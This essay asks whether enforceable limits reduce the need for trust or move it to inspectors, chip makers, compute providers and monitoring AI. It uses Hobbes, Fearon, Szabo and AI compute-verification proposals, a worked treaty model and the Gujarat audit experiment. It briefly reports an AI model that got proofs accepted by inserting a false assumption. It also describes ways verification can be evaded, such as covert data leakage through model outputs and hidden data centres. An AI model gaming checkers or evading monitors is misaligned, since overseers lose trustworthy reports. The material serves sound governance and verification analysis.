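# Whether enforceable limits reduce the need for trust or move it to inspectors, chip makers, cloud providers and monitoring AI

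## Why binding an actor means trusting someone else

States, companies and other powerful actors often accept limits that someone else checks. States admit inspectors under arms-control treaties, listed companies open their books to auditors, and recent proposals for artificial intelligence (AI) would let outsiders confirm what a developer does with its computers. These arrangements are binding mechanisms, which make breaking a limit impossible, detectable or damaging to the actor, so that restraint does not depend on the actor's intentions. Someone still has to check compliance and punish violations, and anyone who relies on the limit has to trust whoever does this.

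Restaurant hygiene inspection illustrates the terms used here. The restaurant is the bound actor, whose conduct the mechanism restricts. In other cases the bound actor may be a state, a company or an AI system. The diner is the relying party, who depends on the restaurant keeping to the hygiene rules. The health inspector is the verifier, a person, body or device that checks whether the bound actor keeps the limit. The licensing office, which can close the kitchen, is the enforcer. The diner does not need to know anything about the cook's character, but she does need the inspector to refuse bribes from the cook and the inspector's thermometer to work. The inspector, licensing office and thermometer maker are all trusted parties, meaning verifiers, enforcers or suppliers whose failure could defeat the mechanism unnoticed. Relocated trust is what the diner must now believe about them instead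 of about the cook.

### Good conduct as evidence

An actor that behaves well while it is weak may do so from principle, or because misbehaving would do it more harm than good. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes distinguished just persons from just acts. He argued that someone who refrains from wrong out of fear does not become righteous, because his will follows "the apparent benefit of what he is to do". If both kinds of actor are certain to behave well while weak, then seeing one behave well does not make either explanation more likely. Their behavior diverges once misconduct becomes safe, and by then anyone relying on the actor may have no remedy.

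Hobbes thought that only two things could strengthen a promise: fear of the consequences of breaking it, and pride in appearing not to need to break it. He wrote that this pride was too rare to count on, especially among people who pursue wealth, command or pleasure. Even if he was too pessimistic and most actors were principled, an actor's good conduct while it was weak would not show whether it was one of the exceptions.

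Asking the actor about its intentions helps little. The political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) analyses a dispute in which one state may announce how firmly it will resist before the other makes its demand. If the state loses nothing by bluffing, it will say whatever serves it best, so the other side learns nothing from the announcement. Fearon's historical example is July 1914, when Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was accurate but had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering" from St. Petersburg. On Fearon's account, a signal is informative when sending it involves enough loss or risk that a less resolved state might not send it. Professions of restraint are likewise informative when the actor gives up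 something that a merely calculating actor would want to keep.

### The commitment problem

Knowing the actor's motives would not be enough either. Fearon's second argument is that two states can face a commitment problem even if they understand each other perfectly and their motives never change. Both prefer some bargain to fighting, but one of them will later have reason to break it, and nobody can make it comply.

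Before 1914, German and Austrian leaders feared Russia's growing military power. Russian leaders, fearing an attack while they were still relatively weak, might have liked to promise not to press so hard in the Balkans that they endangered Austria-Hungary. But a stronger Russia could have pressed harder and Austria would have had to accept it, so Russia would have been tempted to do so whatever its wider ambitions. Fearon considers such a promise so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He suggests that this problem may have made Berlin more willing to risk war, but does not claim that it caused the war by itself.

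His model of a rising power shows the mechanism in numbers. Two states, A and B, dispute a good, and controlling all of it for one period is worth 1. Both states value each later period at 0.9 of the one before, so permanent control is worth 10. A war costs each side 1, and the winner keeps everything. A's chance of winning is 30% now and will be 70% from the next period on.

- If B fights now, B can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6, and A can expect 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2.
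- A permanent split of 70% to B and 30% to A would give them 7 and 3, so both prefer it to war.
- From the second period, however, A can demand 80%. B would then do no better by fighting, and gives in.
- B's best hope from peace is therefore the whole good for one period and a fifth of it afterwards, worth 2.8 in all. Fighting now is worth 6, so B attacks.

In general, B attacks when δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning before and after its rise, c is B's cost of war and δ is the weight on the next period. Here the left side is 0.33 and the right side is 0.01, so B attacks.

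A, the rising state, ends up with 2 when it could have had 3, because it cannot make its promise believable. A third party able to hold A to the split would leave both A and B better off. So a bound actor may have its own reasons to want the binding, and being willing to accept it does not prove good character.

Repeated dealing often keeps people honest without a third party, since a cheat loses later business. It doesn't help Fearon's two gunslingers, because the victim of the first betrayal is not there to retaliate. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, though each prefers living in peace to an open gunfight. Without an effective sheriff, neither can rely on the other. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) described a milder danger, a "reciprocal fear of surprise attack", in which neither side wants to strike unless it expects the other to. Fearon thinks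 two states should be able to talk their way out of that danger, but talking does not help the gunslingers.

A rising state can also hand over or limit the sources of its new strength. Fearon sees an example in the old diplomatic practice of letting rivals make compensating gains when one state acquired territory. This is an alternative to an outside enforcer when others can see the strength change hands, as they can with land. When the strength is harder to observe, others again need a verifier to confirm that the actor has given it up.

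Powell (2006) holds that wars over supposedly indivisible stakes are really commitment problems too. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an undated LessWrong essay, extends Fearon's argument to states competing to build artificial superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one of them succeeds. That conclusion depends on how large and how sudden an advantage the technology would give, because B's decision in the model depends on the size of the expected shift in power relative to the cost of war.

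### Impossible, detectable, costly

The three ways of binding an actor place different burdens on the relying party.

When a mechanism makes a violation impossible, the relying party no longer has to trust the bound actor's motives. It must instead trust that the mechanism was built well, that there is no way around it, and that whoever can lift the restriction will not give the actor that access.

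Making a violation detectable means arranging for a verifier to notice it. Detection restrains an actor only if someone will act on the report or the actor dislikes exposure. Even then, the actor may already have got what it wanted before anyone responds.

Deterring violations with penalties requires an enforcer who is able and willing to impose them. Hobbes wrote that the punishment must outweigh the benefit people expect from breaking their word. The penalty must be larger still when some violations go undetected. If the verifier catches one violation in four, and the actor cares only about its expected gain, the penalty must be more than four times what a violation brings in. The computer scientist Nick Szabo, in *Smart Contracts*, calls punishment after the fact "reactive" security and argues that good contract design can reduce but never remove the need for it.

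All three weaken as the bound actor grows stronger. A fine that deters a small company may be a running expense for a large one, and a more skilled actor may find a way around the restriction or deceive the inspector. A mechanism's success last year is therefore weak evidence that it will work next year if the actor has become much more capable in between, and that growth in capability is what made binding attractive in the first place.

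### Who guards the guard

Once a verifier or enforcer is in place, someone has to trust them too. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) traced this problem to the Roman satirist Juvenal, who mocked husbands for setting guards over their wives when nobody could trust the guards. A speaker in Plato's *Republic* dismisses as absurd the idea that a guardian should need a guard. If Juvenal is right, the guards need guards of their own, and so on without end, but Hurwicz notes that an infinity of guardians "is not usually available". Having each guardian watch several others may not solve this, because they may run out of capacity to watch. Hurwicz thought the regress could stop in practice, partly because some people's own ethics rule out corruption.

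Political philosophers faced the largest version of this problem when they asked who restrains the state. Hobbes held that "covenants, without the sword, are but words", so people who want peace must give all their power to a sovereign, either one man or one assembly, whom everyone fears enough to keep their agreements. He ended the regress of enforcers there, deliberately leaving nothing to bind the sovereign. The subjects make their covenant with each other, and the sovereign is not a party to it. Besides his legal reasons for this, Hobbes gave a practical one. If the sovereign held power on conditions, some subjects might claim that the sovereign had broken them while others denied it. No judge would stand above both sides to decide, so the dispute would be settled by force, and the people would be back in the condition they had set up a sovereign to escape.

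John Locke, in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), thought this a bad bargain, though his target was absolute monarchy in general and the passage does not name Hobbes. He observes that defenders of absolute rule grant that subjects need laws and judges against one another, yet treat it as sedition to ask for protection against the ruler. That supposes people so foolish that they guard against polecats and foxes "but are content, nay, think it safety, to be devoured by lions". He adds that a subject and an absolute prince have no common judge, so they are still in the state of nature with each other. In his view the subject is worse off than before, because he has lost the right to defend himself against someone "corrupted with flattery, and armed with power". Locke's remedy was to give law-making to collective bodies whose members live under the laws they make.

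Hobbes is right that a conditional enforcer needs someone to judge whether it has met the conditions, and Locke's assembly does not solve that problem. Locke is also right that an enforcer strong enough to stop everyone else is itself the greatest danger they face. Locke's objection is more useful for judging a binding mechanism, because it is about how much harm the enforcer could do compared with how much it prevents.

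A guard can go wrong through capture or misuse. Capture means that a trusted party serves the bound actor because of bribery, pressure, shared interest or infiltration, as when the wife wins over her guard. Misuse means that a trusted party uses its access or power for its own ends, for example to spy or to coerce. Locke's lion is the extreme case. Remedies for the two can conflict, because weakening an enforcer leaves it less power to misuse but makes it easier for a rich bound actor to capture.

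### Trusted third parties as security holes

In computer security, Szabo (2001) argues in *Trusted Third Parties Are Security Holes* that designing a protocol around a trusted third party creates a weakness that someone will have to fix by other means. His main example is the certificate authority, a company that vouches for the identity of websites and their users. Cryptographers had treated it as a minor assumption, but Szabo reports that it became by far the most expensive component, at several hundred dollars for a certificate against a few dollars for the software. He also reports that its identity checks were far more vulnerable to attack than the cryptography around them. A trusted third party that every user depends on also gains the power to decide who may take part.

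Szabo endorses a proposal by Alan Karp, Mark Miller and others to replace the verb "trusts" with "is vulnerable to". This is a good habit because it exposes risks that the word "trusted" makes sound like strengths. A reader told that a treaty "is vulnerable to its inspectorate" is more likely to ask who pays the inspectors than one told that it "relies on a trusted inspectorate".

Szabo does not treat the slogan as a reason to reject all guards, though. He concedes that no protocol is wholly free of such assumptions, so every protocol has holes, and rejecting all guards for that reason would mean rejecting every protocol. He counts it a big win to replace a complicated third party with a simpler one plus some mathematics. He also allows that trust can be well informed, as when someone trusts body armour because others have tested it thoroughly. This suggests a reply to the regress, which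 is that some guards are easier to judge than the person they guard. Body armour has one job and no motives, and anyone can test a sample by shooting at it. Likewise, an inspector with a narrow task, a long record and little to gain from lying may deserve more trust than a secretive government with a great deal to gain. Whether it is better to rely on the inspector depends on how likely each is to fail and how much harm each failure would do.

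Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, compares human inspectors with computer code as ways to verify AI agreements between rival states. Inspectors notice and remember things outside their remit, and nobody can prove that they will not pass them on. Code can be written to retain and transmit only what the task requires, and every party can read it down to the byte before it runs. But the parties must also trust the chips that run it. Harack starts with confidential computing, a hardware feature that protects data while a chip is working on it and that Nvidia's recent AI chips support. He judges it probably adequate for commercial models, but thinks it might be foolhardy to rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China. For the gravest secrets, he suggests adding an extremely secure neutral data centre that both sides oversee. Inspectable code therefore reduces the need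 to trust inspectors but increases the need to trust chips, and adding the data centre to address that means trusting the people in charge of it.

Current proposals for AI rely on four kinds of trusted party. Inspectors visit sites or examine records and report what they find. Chip makers build the processors and usually hold the root key, the secret key on which trust in a chip's signature ultimately depends. Without it, a chip's attestation, its digitally signed report of the software it has loaded, would prove nothing. Compute providers rent out or run the data centres where developers train and use AI, so they can watch their customers and cut them off. Monitoring AI checks the conduct of another AI system, a company or a state, and is most appealing where there is more activity than people could read. Hobbes's distinction is hardest to apply to monitoring AI, because a monitor that behaves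 well under test may be doing so for either of his two reasons.

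## Listing what must be trusted and comparing it with trusting the actor

Szabo recommends reading "trusts" as "is vulnerable to", which works best as a written exercise. The relying party lists every claim that must be true for the mechanism to work, and notes who could make each one false, what they would gain, and whether anyone would notice. This trust list itemises the relocated trust so that the relying party can compare it with trusting the bound actor.

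Suppose two fictional rival states, Northland and Southland, agree to cap the computing power either may use to train an AI model. The figures given for them are also invented. As Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), some agreements require each state to prove its own compliance while checking the other's. Northland and Southland must do both, so each is a bound actor and a relying party. The list below shows what Southland must trust, and Northland would draw up its own.

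### The trust list

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, break a limit on computing power into three conditions: every monitored facility must keep to the limit, all new AI chips must go to monitored facilities, and inspectors must find existing chips and bring them under monitoring. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, instead use four claims: the state's declarations about its computing are accurate, the declared work follows the rules, known data centres do no undeclared work, and there are no undeclared data centres. If all four are true, the state cannot have used a large amount of computing power to break the agreement.

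These conditions all concern Northland's conduct. Southland also needs claims about the people and devices that check it.

| Claim | Who could make it false | Would anyone notice? | What they would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southland knows of every large group of AI chips in Northland | Northland's government, or a dealer selling chips off the books | Probably not, if the site is small | A training run above the cap, or the price of the chips |
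| Known data centres do only the work Northland declares | Northland's government, or a company running a data centre | Yes, if instruments cover every cable | A training run above the cap |
| The instruments report what really happens | The instrument maker, or anyone holding its signing keys | Only if Southland can open and test some of them | Money or favour from Northland |
| The instruments do nothing else | The instrument maker, or its government | Only if someone looks for hidden functions | Secrets from both states' data centres |
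| Inspectors pass on what they find | The inspectors and their superiors | Yes, if both states see the raw data | Bribes, promotion or a quiet life |
| The enforcer acts on real violations and on nothing else | The enforcer | Yes, though perhaps too late | Power over both states |

All of these claims must be true at once, so extra care over one does not make up for neglect of another. Baker and colleagues observe that a state planning to cheat will choose the route on which the verifier is least likely to catch it. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations in known data centres but only 40% of those in hidden ones, Southland should count on 40%. This is a rule of thumb, because a state might find the weakest point too expensive to exploit, or might spread a violation over several routes in amounts too small to notice.

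Whether anyone would notice a failure matters as much as who could cause it. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms for monitoring and enforcing AI rules, and argues that the hardware need not be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence. Ansari likens this standard to the one the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses in nuclear inspection. If tampering leaves evidence, Southland has a chance to respond instead of believing itself safe while Northland goes on cheating.

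Who must be trusted depends on the checking method. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares ways to confirm that an AI service did the computation it claims. A secure enclave, a walled-off part of a processor, is fast, but users must trust the hardware vendor and the enclave's design. Another method has several providers repeat the computation and settles any dispute, so users need only one provider to be honest. Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust the hardware vendor but take a lot of computation to produce.

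Software engineers already write lists like this. *TrustMee* (2026), which describes a system for checking the signed reports that chips produce, explicitly assumes that standard cryptography is secure, that no attacker controls the computer doing the checking, and that the approved checking code is correct for each type of chip. The paper also separates whether the checking code is safe to run from whether its answers are right. The code runs in isolation, so a malicious version should not be able to take over the computer, but a faulty version could still give the wrong answer. Southland should be just as specific, because it might be safe to let an inspector into a building but unwise to believe the inspector's report.

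### Incompetence, capture and misuse

Besides capture and misuse, a trusted party can fail through incompetence, when it tries to do its job but misses a violation. These three kinds of failure need different remedies, and misuse can do harm even when the bound actor keeps every promise.

Engineers at a company that makes monitoring devices for data-centre cables might leave a bug that loses some of the traffic, or leave a gap on purpose because Northland asked for one. They might also add a hidden function for spying or sabotage, a danger that Baker and colleagues raise for devices of this kind. Someone examining one faulty device might not be able to tell whether the fault was deliberate, but a long run of errors would be better evidence. Honest mistakes should produce some false alarms as well as misses, and should affect both states, whereas errors by a supplier under Northland's influence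 will tend to favour Northland.

Better instruments reduce the risk of incompetence but not of disloyalty, and an instrument that records more also gives a spy more to steal. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, because the openness that shows a state is complying may also make it less secure. Baker and colleagues suggest that both states prevent misuse by adopting the same simple, open designs, scanning the devices for additions, and physically limiting how much data can leave them. Preventing capture requires other measures, such as a supply chain that the verifier trusts and regular inspection of a random sample of devices for signs of tampering.

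### What makes a trusted party easier to judge

Five features make a trusted party easier to judge than the actor bound by the limits: a narrow task, output that others can check, little to gain from betrayal, independence from that actor, and replaceability. A state racing its rival to build advanced AI has none of these features.

A narrow task leaves fewer ways to fail and makes past performance a better guide to future performance. An electricity meter measures one quantity, and Southland can test it against another meter. Southland would have to judge Northland's government by forecasting how that government will respond to elections, wars and technical breakthroughs. But someone must cover whatever a narrow task leaves out. Ansari notes that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. A task is no longer narrow when one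 body both detects and punishes violations, or when the rule is so vague that the verifier must decide what counts as dangerous.

An untrusted party can still be useful if others can check its output. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) applies this idea to solvers, programs that answer the logical questions involved in proving software correct. The solver must supply a certificate with each answer, and a separate, mathematically verified program checks the certificate. There are two such checkers, written separately. A "trust manifest" records what the result still depends on. Such checks work only if they test the right thing. The paper mentions an AI model that learned to get its proofs accepted by inserting a false assumption, from which anything can be proved. In inspections, negative findings are also hard to check. Southland can confirm a report of a hidden data centre by looking at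 the site, but a report that there are none doesn't identify a site to check.

A verifier often has much less to gain from betrayal than the bound actor does. A meter maker that helps Northland cheat might win a contract, while Northland might gain a lasting military advantage. That difference shrinks if Northland can share its gains. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect attempts to cheat to come from well-resourced states, which can offer a great deal to a company or an official. A trusted party may also have its own interests, such as a cloud company that gets to see how a competitor trains its models.

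Independence matters because the bound actor needs leverage over a verifier to capture it. Northland has that leverage if it pays the inspectors, licenses their firm or can arrest their families. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes independence a core principle for outside assessments of AI companies, and asks that auditors be genuine third parties with carefully managed conflicts of interest. Rules on computing power have so far involved little independent checking. Ansari finds that the European Union's AI Act, a 2023 United States executive order (since revoked) and Britain's voluntary approach all relied on self-reported figures and set up no independent technical means of verifying them.

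A relying party that can dismiss a poor verifier needs less certainty before hiring one. It can start with a trial, and the verifier knows it could lose the work. Southland cannot replace Northland's government, and some suppliers are almost as hard to replace. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and add that flaws in the hardware itself usually cannot be repaired after manufacture. But a market with many interchangeable suppliers would be harder to monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten think monitoring chip production is feasible because so few firms can make advanced AI chips.

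### Three designs for the cap

The trust list shows where a mechanism could fail. To decide whether the mechanism is better than nothing, Southland needs rough numbers for four things:

- d is the chance that Northland would exceed the cap if nothing bound it.
- q is the chance that an honest verifier would detect the violation.
- c is the chance that Northland captures the verifier, given that it means to cheat.
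- m is the expected loss from misuse, on a scale where one undetected violation costs 1.

Without a mechanism, Southland's expected loss is d. With one, the verifier catches a violation only if it both stays honest and notices, which has probability (1 − c)q. If catching a violation prevents the harm, the expected loss is

d[1 − (1 − c)q] + m.

The mechanism therefore helps only if m, the harm from misuse, is less than d(1 − c)q, the harm the mechanism prevents.

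Let d be 0.30, and consider three designs.

Under design A, Northland's chips report on their own activity, and a vendor under Northland's control signs the reports. The measurements are good, but Northland can probably get the vendor to sign false reports. Design B uses monitoring devices that both states have checked. They miss more than the chips would, but they would be hard for Northland to corrupt. Design C puts a single international agency in charge of inspections and gives it a remote switch that can turn off AI chips in either state. There is a 12% chance that someone misuses the switch, and the harm would be three times that of an undetected violation, so m is 0.36.

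| Design | q | c | m | Harm prevented, d(1 − c)q | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | – | – | – | – | 0.300 |
| A: reports signed by Northland's vendor | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.081 | 0.229 |
| B: jointly checked devices | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.189 | 0.131 |
| C: one agency with an off switch | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.2565 | 0.404 |

Design A has better instruments than B but prevents less than half as much harm. Spending more on A's measurements would hardly help, because even with perfect detection its expected loss would be 0.22. Northland would still capture the vendor seven times in ten. Design C is the best of the three at catching violations but is worse than having no mechanism, because the agency would be a greater danger to Southland than the violations it is meant to catch.

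C is a plausible design, since four of the eight proposals for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed included kill switches. Baker and colleagues advise caution with verification tools that double as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of them. If such a rule cut the chance of misuse from 12% to 2%, C's expected loss would fall to about 0.10, better than B's. But if Northland were one of those parties, it could stall action against itself. If that raised c to 0.5, the expected loss would be about 0.22. Baker and colleagues also describe a milder option in which chips need regular licences to keep working and the verifier can see each licence but cannot refuse it.

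Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose something close to design B. A gateway device on every link between a data centre and the outside world computes hashes of the traffic. A hash is a short fingerprint that does not reveal the data but would no longer match if someone altered the data later. The verifier receives only the hashes. It can later pick some of them and require the operator to send the original data to a secure facility, which reruns the computation without showing the data to the verifier.

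The proposal tries to avoid any processor that both sides must trust. A passive optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives, so the operator can confirm that only hashes leave. The gateway needs random numbers to overwrite parts of the traffic that could carry hidden messages, and either side could abuse those numbers if it chose them alone. Each side therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two. The proposal's diagrams use one colour for the parts the verifier relies on and another for the parts the operator relies on, which is much like listing what each side must trust.

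Some trust remains, because Cankaya and colleagues assume that guards or cameras keep traffic from leaving the building any other way. They also calculate that an operator could hide data in the ordinary answers of AI models and, in the worst case, leak about 40 megabits per second from a cluster of 200,000 chips, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Nobody has yet tested the whole system. Rerunning the computations needs infrastructure that both states trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". The value of 0.7 for q is generous for the system as it stands, but might be reasonable for a finished one.

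### Adding deterrence

So far d has stayed the same under every design, which assumes Northland would try to cheat just as often with a verifier watching. A calculating state would take the verifier into account. Let G be Northland's gain from an undetected violation, and L its net loss if the verifier catches it. Northland can then expect to gain from cheating only if (1 − c)q is below G/(G + L).

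Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same threshold for a state under an arms-control treaty, without the allowance for capture. Inspection games are mathematical models in which a verifier checks someone who has a reason to break the rules. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, trace them to work on arms control in the 1960s and survey later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

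If G is 1 and L is 2, the threshold is one third. Northland's chance of getting caught is 0.27 under design A, 0.63 under B and 0.855 under C, so only A fails to deter it. If deterrence works perfectly, the only loss left under B and C is misuse. B's expected loss drops to 0.02. C's drops to 0.36, which is still worse than the 0.30 Southland faces with no mechanism, because the agency under C is more dangerous than Northland was.

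Southland could make A deter as well by raising the net loss above about 2.7, even if the vendor became no more honest. The trust list would then have to include an enforcer strong enough to impose that penalty. Deterrence also becomes harder as the prize grows. If winning the AI race were worth 10 to Northland and L stayed at 2, the threshold would be 0.83. B would no longer deter, though it would still catch many violations.

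False alarms also weaken deterrence, because Northland can be punished even when it complies. If a false alarm happens with probability a and reduces Northland's payoff by F, the threshold in Avenhaus's condition for compliance rises to (G + aF)/(G + L). With a at 0.1 and F at 0.5, it rises from 0.33 to 0.35. That change is small, but false alarms have a larger effect on the verifier's incentives. When the verifier expects Northland to comply, it expects any alarm to be false, so it would rather not inspect. Northland can anticipate this, and in the model it then cheats some of the time. Avenhaus shows that the verifier can restore full compliance by committing to inspect every time at an announced false-alarm rate, if Northland believes the announcement.

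### Estimating the inputs

Engineers have the best methods for estimating q. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) reports that IAEA safeguards modelling aims for about a 90% chance of detection when a state diverts a significant amount of nuclear material. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Nuclear Safeguards Selection and Optimization* (Ward and Schneider, 2016) simulates ways a state might cheat at a uranium enrichment plant, calculates the chance of detection, and uses the results to decide where to spend a limited inspection budget.

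A verifier can calculate exactly how likely random checks are to catch false records. If an operator misreports a fraction f of its records and the verifier checks k records at random, the chance of catching at least one false record is 1 − (1 − f)^k. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would catch misreporting of one record in a thousand with 96% probability, however many records there are. But this doesn't tell Southland its chance of catching Northland, which could keep its records accurate and train the model somewhere else.

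A test on cooperative subjects can also make q look too high. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training from power use and similar signals with 95% accuracy, but adds that nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Avenhaus gives an example from Munich's public transport, where inspectors checked tickets at roughly the rate he recommends, based on his theory. In theory the fines should have covered the cost of the inspectors, but they covered about half. One reason he gives is that habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone.

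Hidden data centres may set the real limit on q. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, but located the facilities housing only 15% of them. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used public sources, so a determined inspectorate would find more. Satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100s) but might miss smaller ones. None of the three designs addresses undeclared sites. If Southland had only a 40% chance of finding one, its expected loss under design B would be 0.21 instead of 0.13, and B would only just deter.

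There is no comparable way to estimate c or m. Successful capture stays secret, so the known cases are mostly failures. There is no history of remote off switches for a rival's data centres from which to estimate misuse. A verifier's clean record may mean that it is honest or that nobody has yet offered it enough to corrupt it. Southland's officials may also misjudge these numbers, because a government that wants the treaty will be inclined to think well of the inspectors.

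The inputs also affect each other. The better an instrument is, the more Northland gains by corrupting whoever runs it, so improving q may raise c. One weakness could also defeat several safeguards at once. The formula treats all violations as equally harmful and assumes that catching one undoes the damage, which is doubtful if Northland has already trained the model and copied it. It also ignores the cost of running the mechanism. If Southland relaxes its other precautions because it has a treaty, an undetected violation could hurt it more than it would have without the treaty. Both countries must sign the treaty, and Northland will make its own calculation based on its own view of the danger from Southland and the agency.

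The inputs are so uncertain that Southland learns more by asking how wrong a guess would have to be to change its decision. With the other inputs fixed, design B is better than no mechanism until c reaches about 0.90, and it deters Northland until c reaches about 0.52, so Southland does not need to settle whether c is 0.1 or 0.3. Design C is worthwhile only if the chance of misuse is below about 8.5%, or 10% if deterrence works perfectly. Nobody could estimate the chance of misuse by an agency that does not yet exist precisely enough to tell 8.5% from 12%, which is a strong reason not to give it the switch.

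## Judging inspectors and auditors

Southland's trust list includes the claim that inspectors pass on what they find. Southland can learn the terms on which an inspector works by asking five questions, though it cannot directly check the inspector's integrity.

- Who appoints the verifier? A bound actor that can choose will prefer a lenient one.
- Who pays the verifier, and can anyone vary the pay according to the findings?
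- What may the verifier see? An honest inspector who may visit only three buildings learns nothing about the fourth.
- Who checks the verifier's work, and how soon?
- What can the verifier carry away? Notes, recordings and memories may be useful to people who have no interest in the limit.

How a verifier is appointed, paid and checked affects how easily the actor bound by the limits can capture it. Even an honest and competent verifier can find only what its access allows. The more information a verifier can take away, the more harm misusing that information can do.

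### Pollution audits in Gujarat

A randomized experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested changes to how auditors are appointed, paid and checked. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an audit system that the Gujarat High Court set up in 1996. Highly polluting plants had to submit a yearly audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in air and wastewater, and reported to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

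The court had tried to limit conflicts of interest. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor for false reports. But regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At the price plants paid, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. A companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), adds that many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their auditing business because they could not do accurate work at a profit.

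The study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who appointed the auditor? | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid? | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central fund, at a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year |
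| Who checked the work? | In practice, almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random 20% of readings without warning |
| Did accuracy affect pay? | No | Yes, in the second year: 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors, 40,000 for the next quarter and 52,500 for the most accurate half |

The colleges repeated one reading in five, usually within a couple of weeks, measuring the same pollutants in the same places. If they picked readings independently, they had an 89% chance of repeating at least one of ten readings an auditor had invented. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old rules so that the researchers could compare reported with measured pollution in both groups.

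Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulate matter from boiler chimneys, but the colleges found 59% of plants over it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance. For particulate matter, auditors placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. Honest readings scatter because pollution varies, but these auditors' readings bunched just below the limit, where they were least likely to attract attention. Anyone who has to judge a verifier can look for the same pattern in its past reports.

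The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still placed 39% of plants just below the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' measurements. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more pollution at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old, so better auditors moving to the new system cannot explain the result. This comparison also suggests that the firms had been able to measure pollution all along, that the main fault in the old system was capture, and that more training would have done little.

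Plants responded to the more truthful audits by polluting less. About six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at control plants. J-PAL, the researchers' own network, reports a 28% reduction in its case study *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the estimate for air pollution alone was not statistically significant. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. Part of the effect comes from a few control plants with extremely high readings. Capping those readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the readings were genuine.

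Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they cannot say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. If nobody repeats the measurements, a plant can add a bribe to the auditor's fixed fee. Repeating them achieves little if lenient auditors still win more business, and random assignment fails if the fee does not cover the cost of an honest audit. Paying for accuracy seems to have had its own effect, because reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped when the bonuses began, but the researchers did not randomize that comparison.

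More inspection did not have the same effect. In a parallel experiment, the researchers increased visits by the regulator's own inspection teams from about two a year to about four at randomly chosen plants. Preliminary results in the companion report show that the regulator cited these plants for more violations, but their pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from a penalty. A relying party should therefore ask what happens to a finding before it pays for more visits.

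Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. Software now matches auditors to plants, so officials and auditors cannot choose who audits whom, and plants pay a fixed cost. The money may again come from the audited plant, but the plant can no longer offer more for a favorable report or switch auditors. Auditors in the experiment were paid from a central fund, so the measured gains may not fully carry over to the statewide system.

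### From factories to states

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors or countries. But J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* says it is reasonable to expect similar results wherever the audited firm chooses and pays the auditor, if the reforms fit local institutions. That is plausible for companies under a government that can change the rules of the audit market. Treaties between states differ in three ways that make such reforms much weaker.

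One is that Gujarat had an authority above both parties. The regulator helped impose the new rules on the plants, and in the year before the study it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them. No authority can do this to a major power. Even in Gujarat, around three plants in ten submitted no audit in a given year, often without punishment, and the new rules did not significantly change that.

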